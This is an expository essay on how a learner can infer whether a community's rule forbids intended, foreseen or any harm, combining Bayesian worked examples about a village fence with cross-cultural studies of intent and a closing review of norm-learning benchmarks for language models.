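*Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023) tests the size principle quantitatively, though on the question of whom a rule covers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir showed 480 adults an island, in most conditions home to two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. A video pointed out four violations, such as wearing a ribbon, all by members of one group, although some members of the other group wore ribbons too. The size principle favors a rule for the first group alone by 625 to 1 if that group makes up 20% of the population, but by only 2.4 to 1 if it makes up 80%. People's answers shifted in the predicted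 direction, but much less than the principle predicts. They limited the rule to that group in 54% of usable trials when it was small and 43% when it was large. They seem to have strongly expected from the start that rules apply to everyone.

These experiments provide less evidence about intent than they may appear to. People could agree that a rule forbids causing damage but not allowing it, and still disagree about whether it covers the indifferent driver, who causes the damage. The most relevant result is from Ayars and Nichols's third study. People who had read about strict liability laws, which punish accidents too, were more likely to think that a new rule also covered accidents.

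May explains how Nichols extends the size principle to foreseen harm. Making a classmate cry to create a diversion is one of many ways to knowingly make one cry. If adults condemn only cases like this, a child can infer that the rule is about intended harm. But May also points out that many everyday wrongs are careless or foreseeable, such as unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Any account of moral learning has to explain how people learn those wider rules too.

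A bigger problem is that the child has to know which harms were intended. If a villager points out a crushed fence as a violation, the odds in favor of "never crush a fence on purpose" over "never crush a fence" are multiplied by

P(intended, given what the learner saw) / share of all crushings that are intended

Suppose 20% of crushings are intended. An example the learner knows was deliberate favors the rule about purpose by 5 to 1. But if all crushings look alike to the learner, it can only give each one a 20% chance of being intended. The ratio is then 1 to 1, and no number of examples will help it learn which rule applies.

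### Punishments when intent is uncertain

A learner who also sees which harms go unpunished can better tell which rule applies. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats a punishment as a signal to everyone who sees or hears about it, and the absence of punishment can also be a signal.

Call "never crush a fence" the strict rule and "never crush a fence on purpose" the intent rule. Suppose the neighbors follow whichever rule they have 95% of the time, so they punish 95% of breaches and 5% of everything else. For now, suppose also that the rule affects only their reactions and not how people drive. The learner doesn't know whether a given harm was intended, so it averages over both possibilities. If q is the probability that the harm was intended, then

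P(punished | strict rule) = 0.95

P(punished | intent rule) = 0.95 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q)

For the driver who crushed the fence on an ordinary day, inverse planning gave q = 0.06. The probability that the neighbors let him off is 0.05 under the strict rule and 0.896 under the intent rule, so if they do, that favors the intent rule by about 18 to 1. For another driver, who crushed the fence in plain view during the roadworks, q = 0.66. The probability that the neighbors punish him is 0.95 under the strict rule and 0.644 under the intent rule, so if they do, that favors the strict rule by only about 1.5 to 1.

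| Chance the harm was intended | If unpunished, odds for the intent rule | If punished, odds for the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.06 | 18 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.66 | 7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Both rules condemn deliberate harm, so a newcomer who wants to know which one applies learns most from what happens after obvious accidents.

The village may also have no rule about fences, or its rule may cover foreseen harm as well as intended harm, as the *Criminal Damage Act 1971* does. Suppose the learner gives all four possibilities the same prior. The driver on the ordinary day had a 37% chance of knowing about the fence, while the driver during the roadworks certainly saw it.

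| Rule | P(first driver let off) | P(second driver punished) | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4% |
| No harm | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4% |
| No foreseen harm | 0.62 | 0.95 | 47% |
| No intended harm | 0.90 | 0.64 | 46% |

Two reactions are enough to make the strict rule and the absence of a rule unlikely, but they leave the other two rules about equally likely. To tell those two apart, the learner needs to see how the neighbors treat a driver who is clearly indifferent. If they punish him, the odds are 19 to 1 in favor of the rule about foreseen harm.

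The learner also has to keep track of who acted in each case. If the two drivers are different people, the two reactions together favor the intent rule over the strict rule by about 12 to 1. If they are the same man, and his intent was the same on both trips, the reactions favor neither rule, because under either one the neighbors must have got one case right and one wrong. But he may not have known about the fence the first time and then broken it on purpose the second. If the chance of that is 37%, as in the earlier example with an extra kind of driver, the odds for the intent rule are about 8 to 1.

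All these figures assume that the neighbors are reliable. If they punished only half of all breaches, letting off the driver on the ordinary day would favor the intent rule by less than 2 to 1, because they might just have left a breach unpunished. They may also punish people who have broken no rule. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) cites evidence that many punishments come from errors, delayed reactions, blind revenge or retaliation against an earlier punisher. The neighbors can't observe intent directly either, so q should be the probability that *they* think the harm was intended.

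### Evidence from conduct alone

When the newcomer never sees anyone react to a crushed fence, the villagers' own conduct can reveal an intent rule only if they accept a harm as a side effect but forgo an equal gain that requires the same harm as a means. The doctrine of double effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, draws this contrast.

The two medicine deliveries fit this pattern. They bring the same benefit at the same cost, but one driver would crush a fence on his way through and the other would break one up for boards. With the welfare weights used earlier, each delivery is worth 1.25 units to the driver, or −0.75 if it breaks a rule he cares about. Suppose that the first driver goes ahead and the second refuses. With β = 1, the probabilities are:

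| Rule | Goes ahead (side effect) | Refuses (means) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| No harm | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| No intended harm | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Neither choice alone is enough to identify the intent rule, because going ahead is just as likely without a rule and refusing is just as likely under the strict rule. If the learner starts with equal probabilities, one such pair of choices raises the probability of the intent rule to 57%, and five pairs raise it to 98%. Both drivers know about the damage, so a rule against foreseen harm makes the same predictions here as the strict rule. These choices can therefore also separate the intent rule from the foreseen-harm rule, which the punishments left equally probable.

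The two cases have to match closely, though. If the effort of pulling up the boards took 2 units off the value of the second driver's delivery, the delivery would be worth −0.75 to him without any rule, and he would refuse as often as if he were following one. He might also refuse because he dislikes handling splintered wood or knows the owner. In ordinary life, using a harm as a means often takes more work than causing it as a side effect, so a learner could easily conclude that someone is following a rule when he is only avoiding effort.

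Obedience to the intent rule is even harder to detect when the agent would want the harm for its own sake. A driver who wants to damage the fence but obeys the rule takes the road, just as a driver who cares about the fence would. When the harm would be a means to something else, observers can at least see the benefit that the agent gave up.

The precautions people take are another clue to which rule applies. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 20% chance of a fence around the bend. If he would feel 4 units worse for breaking a strict rule, even by accident, he expects to lose 0.8 units by driving on, so he may get out and look. The intent rule doesn't give him this reason to look. If everyone in the village checks for fences, the village may well punish accidents, but the villagers may check just because they like their neighbors.

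### When the rule changes the apparent intent

So far, the chance that a harm was intended has been the same whichever rule the village has. But if drivers care about the rule, it also affects who takes the lane, and therefore what taking it shows about them. Suppose again that breaking the rule costs a driver 3 units, provided he knows he is breaking it. The same driver takes the lane on the ordinary day and again during the roadworks:

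| Rule the learner assumes | Chance that he is hostile |
|---|---|
| No rule | 66% |
| No harm | 93% |
| No intended harm | 12% |

Under the strict rule, a man who drives through the fence twice must really want it down, because that rule deters indifferent drivers too. He is more likely to be an indifferent driver who chose a poor route if the intent rule applies, since it deters only hostile drivers.

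The learner therefore needs the intent to find the rule and the rule to find the intent. It can infer them together by checking how well each combination of rule and intent predicts everything it saw, both the driving and the punishment. Suppose the neighbors punish this driver after the second crushing, and the learner didn't see how they reacted to the first. Because the chance of hostility is only 12%, punishment is unlikely under the intent rule, and the odds for the strict rule are 6 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1. But two trips down the lane are about 7.7 times as likely under the intent rule, because that rule doesn't punish indifferent drivers. Together, the driving and the punishment reverse the learner's conclusion, favoring the intent rule by about 1.3 to 1.

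Alternating between inferring intent and inferring the rule can be worse than ignoring how each depends on the other. In the simpler case, where the rule doesn't affect how people drive, suppose a learner who believes in the intent rule sees the neighbors punish a harm that had a 66% chance of being intended. Under that rule, the punishment correctly raises the chance to 97%. But if the learner then uses the 97% to test the rule, it counts the punishment twice. Ten such punishments of different drivers should favor the strict rule by 49 to 1. This learner would put the odds at only 1.3 to 1, because it would treat every punished harm as almost certainly intended.

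Hypocrites cause a different kind of confusion, because some people the learner observes may enforce a rule on others but ignore it themselves. When a driver who cares only about time takes the lane, this normally counts against a strict rule by 3.3 to 1. If 30% of such drivers ignored the rule whenever it applied to them, the same observation would count against it by only 1.9 to 1. The learner should therefore estimate separately how much a rule restrains each person and how reliably that person enforces it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews methods for identifying norms, draws a related distinction between descriptive norms, which people follow, and injunctive norms, which they explicitly reinforce. If villagers all enforced a rule about fences but ignored it themselves, the village would have an injunctive norm without the matching descriptive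 one.

An intent rule also gives hypocrites an easy excuse. A villager can call his own crushings accidents and everyone else's deliberate. A newcomer who believed him would learn the right rule but misjudge the drivers. Comparing how the villager describes similar damage by friends, strangers and himself would help expose the double standard.

### Societies that weigh intent differently

The newcomer's starting assumptions may come from a place where people treat accidents differently. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told stories about wrongdoing to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community. Some stories specified whether the act was deliberate or accidental.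 Others included only a motive for or against it, such as seeing valuables in someone's bag, so listeners had to infer the intent. Both kinds of information affected judgments by a similar amount.

Overall, signs of intent multiplied by 5 the odds of a judgment one point more severe on a five-point scale. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning a well and 1.5 for eating a forbidden food. The effect also varied between societies. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not significant overall among the Himba or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Yet people on Yasawa did excuse a man who hit someone in self-defense, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. They did not excuse a man who hit someone because he mistook a play fight for a real one, though people in Los Angeles largely did.

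None of the stories compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect, so the study shows variation in how people treat accidents and excuses, but it doesn't show whether their treatment of the indifferent driver would also vary.

Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* that every society considers intentions in some contexts and ignores them in others. They reject the idea that some societies simply care less about intentions. For example, Astuti and Bloch (2015) report in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring disaster even if the couple didn't know they were related. But the same people treat accidentally killing a neighbor's chicken quite differently from killing it on purpose. American law usually gives intent a lot of weight, but it makes the owner of a wild animal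 liable for injuries the animal causes, regardless of what the owner knew.

If Barrett and Saxe are right, a learner should estimate how much a society cares about intent separately for each kind of act, perhaps borrowing a little from similar acts and places. A newcomer who arrives 95% sure that the village excuses accidental damage can still learn quickly. If the neighbors punish a driver when there is only a 6% chance that the damage was intentional, the newcomer's confidence falls to about 68%. A second such case lowers it to 19%.

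The newcomer also has to distinguish compensation from punishment. Barrett and Saxe point out that communities often make people pay for accidental damage without blaming them, because the payment is meant to restore peace. American courts similarly separate compensation from punitive damages. If every driver in the village has to pay for the fence but only the hostile ones are scolded, a learner who counted both as punishment would wrongly infer the strict rule, which ignores intent.

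### Systems from 2025 and 2026

No system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to both infer intent from behavior and learn a rule that depends on that intent. Recent work on norm learning mostly defines norms by what an observer can see.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), the newest test, puts a newcomer into a simulated café, shop or other place with a hidden rule, such as a strange way of queuing or a door that only some people may use. The 50 rules are all deliberately arbitrary so that a language model can't already know them. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule while going about its own tasks. A red cross appears over anyone who breaks the rule, and the neighbors never make a mistake about whom to punish.

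Claude Opus 5, the best of the language models in the test, later completed its tasks without breaking the rule 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 44.0% of the time, but 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in learning the rule. The models learned mainly from their own violations and much less from other agents'. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed for 56 steps that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups, although it had seen 173 unpunished moves that broke this supposed rule. It dropped the belief only after getting a red cross itself. Learning so little from others would be a serious weakness in learning an intent rule, since much of the evidence comes from seeing other people's accidents go unpunished.

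In NormGym, whether a move breaks a rule depends on where agents are, what they do and sometimes what they did earlier, but never on what they meant to do. *SCENE* (2026) runs a similar test on language models in group chats. Scripted participants demonstrate a norm and react when the model breaks it, and *SCENE* measures how often the model breaks it again.

A fairly small change could make NormGym a test of intent rules. A crowd could push agents into a forbidden area, and the red cross would appear only over those who had walked in by choice. Among agents standing in the same place, some would then have a cross and others would not, and a newcomer who considered only rules about location could never work out why.
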